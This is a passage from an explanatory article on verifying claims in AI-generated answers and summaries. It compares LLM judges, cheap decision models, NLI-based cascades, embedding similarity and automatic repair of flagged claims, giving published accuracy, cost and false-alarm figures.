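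### What LLM judges do with the same claims

An LLM judge gets the source, the claim and written instructions. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses typical instructions. The model must use only the evidence supplied, pay close attention to numbers, units, comparisons and qualifiers such as "approximately", and answer "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence". Under these instructions, B's claim about seizures should get "Contradict" and C's claim about women should get "Not Enough Evidence".

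A judge can check a whole text in one request or check each claim in a separate request. *VERDI* (2026) has the model list the claims, check each against the source and reach a verdict, all in one request. Separate requests keep the model's task simpler, but each one has to include the source again. *PremiseCheck* (2026) notes that splitting multiplies the number of expensive requests.

Cheaper alternatives appeared in 2026. One is the decision model, which answers a question with probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared one such model, Jev, with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines eleven human-labeled collections. Balanced accuracy is the average over the eleven collections, and the rejection rates are calculated from the published counts.

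| | GPT-6 Astra | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Unsupported claims passed | 14.1% | 23.2% |
| Supported claims rejected | 26.6% | 18.2% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $8.93 | $0.048 |

GPT-6 Astra and Jev are nearly equal in accuracy, but GPT-6 Astra accepts far fewer unsupported claims and rejects more supported ones. Checking 1,000 answers with ten claims each would cost about $89 with GPT-6 Astra and 48 cents with Jev.

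Astra's accuracy seems low for a model of its ability. It ran at a low effort setting and used no hidden reasoning on 407 of the claims, but a higher setting raised its score only to 74.1%, and do Rosario and Atef didn't test a prompt that invites reasoning. Debatable labels may also limit every method's measured accuracy, since fair readers could disagree about some of these claims, as with the "Norwegian" study in candidate A.

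*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found similar results in a larger comparison, which tested five decision models against GPT-6 Sol on 9,852 samples. The decision models cost a small fraction as much and matched GPT-6 Sol on some types of hallucination, but not all.

### A single wrong detail is still hard

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report an average of 79.51% on LLM-AggreFact, the best published by mid-November 2026. Their system asks two decision models about each part of a claim and, when needed, also asks a general language model. They sell the system, but they finalized it before the test and released its answers to all 29,320 claims. On average, it caught 77% of unsupported claims and accepted 82% of supported ones.

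The benchmark's CNN/DM part, which pairs long articles with mostly correct summaries of several sentences, comes closest to the problem of near-copies. One of the decision models, checking each summary as a whole, caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while the full system caught 33. Hobbs and Hinson traced eight of the system's gains to checking the summary one sentence at a time, which isolated a single wrong detail. The errors it caught included swapped sides and wrong times or quantities.

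Models that read both texts together can also overlook one bad detail in a good summary. Splitting helps, but 24 of the 57 still went undetected. The rates are rough because there are so few cases, but they fall far short of what a reader would want before trusting a summary of a drug trial.

False alarms typically happen because the checker is too strict. In a sample of its errors on Wikipedia claims, Hobbs and Hinson's system had mostly rejected fair paraphrases or claims with a trivial detail missing. A rule for comparing numbers rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. LLM judges make similar mistakes with rounded numbers. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 often called a claim false if it contained any rounded number, until the researchers changed the prompt.

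Like similarity scores, these checkers can penalize paraphrasing. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five factuality metrics on eleven datasets and found them biased against heavily paraphrased texts and texts that draw on distant parts of the source. The metrics also often disagreed with one another. Checking for support may therefore reduce the penalty for paraphrasing, but it does not remove it.

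### Spending less on easy claims

A small model can handle the clear cases to reduce the number of LLM requests. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) accepts an NLI model's label only when its confidence is above 0.99 and sends the remaining claims to an LLM. Above 0.99, the NLI model was right on 98.5% of claims in one dataset and 90.1% in another. Between 0.90 and 0.95, its accuracy on the first dataset was only about 68%, so a slightly lower threshold would have been much worse. The combination needed about 40% fewer LLM requests than the LLM alone and was marginally more accurate (94.0% against 93.3%, and 86.2% against 85.9%).

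Do Rosario and Atef tried the same idea with Jev and GPT-6 Astra. Their combination cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims and had a balanced accuracy of 74.1%, but it passed 19.2% of unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra alone. Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked about as well, so Jev's confidence did not clearly indicate which of its judgments were wrong. Cheap models save money in both studies, but the second shows that one system can pass more unsupported claims than another with equal accuracy.

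### When a checker starts editing

False alarms do more harm when a system acts on them. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) uses 916 answers from RAGTruth that a trained detector had flagged. A program split the answers into 7,926 claims, and a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each one. Claims with a probability below 0.50 went to repair.

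Mulakkayala and colleagues could compare 6,921 of these claims with annotators' markings of unsupported words. The verifier found 1,035 of the 1,206 unsupported claims, a recall of 0.858. It also flagged 1,549 claims that the annotators had not marked, so its precision was 0.401.

The verifier ranked claims well, with an AUROC of 0.881. Its precision was low largely because unsupported claims were a minority. It flagged 86% of the unsupported claims and 27% of the others, but there were nearly five times as many others. With equal numbers of both, the same rates would give a precision of 0.76. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 raised precision only to 0.464 and reduced recall to 0.789.

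The study then compared three repairs: deleting a flagged claim, replacing it with text from the source, and rewriting it. One claim read "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source mentioned the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both details, while rewriting left "She could face 15 years in prison". The program had not split the sentence into its two claims, so the verifier could only accept or reject them together.

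Replacement selects the fragment of the source that shares the most words with the claim. For a claim about a restaurant's ambiance, it selected an unrelated sentence saying that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming".

Deletion kept 64% of the original text, and rewriting kept 80%. According to a Llama judge, the share of answers with unsupported content fell from 91% to 65% after deletion and to 71% after rewriting. Two other judges also ranked deletion as the most effective, but all three were unreliable. On the 176 answers the annotators considered clean, the Qwen judge reported hallucinations in 74%, and a Gemma judge in 98%. The repair process edited 83.5% of these answers. Some edits may have removed errors the annotators missed, but nobody checked whether the answers became better or worse.

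It might be better to use such a verifier to show flagged claims to a person, who can keep any that were flagged by mistake. Automatic deletion removes those claims too, and a measure that counts only unsupported claims doesn't penalize the loss.

### Where similarity still earns its place

Similarity works well for finding evidence. A cosine search can quickly pick out a few relevant passages from a long source, even if it can't distinguish the right year from the wrong one. An NLI model or an LLM can then check whether those passages support the claim. The search should return several passages, because the one most similar to the claim may describe a different event.

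Embedding similarity can also be used to compare a model's answers with each other. If a model gives very different answers to the same question, it is probably guessing. Detectors often use NLI to decide which answers agree, but *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) found that embedding similarity worked as well and avoided running an NLI model on every pair. Its best setting treated answers as similar only when their vectors were very close. Comparing answers can't catch an error the model repeats every time, such as mentioning seizures in all ten answers about the Oslo trial.

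Low similarity can also reveal an answer on the wrong subject, with very little computation. High similarity is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because an invented biography of a computer scientist still resembles a real one in the same field. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), language models described researchers, and a judge decided whether each description fitted the real person. Descriptions that fitted had an average similarity of 0.88 to the correct description, compared with 0.80 for those that didn't, and the scores overlapped so much that no threshold could separate the two groups.

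A similarity score can therefore help identify texts that need closer checking, but a high score shouldn't be a reason to skip that check. A rule that skipped the more demanding check for every text scoring above 0.95 would mostly skip near-copies, including candidates B and C.
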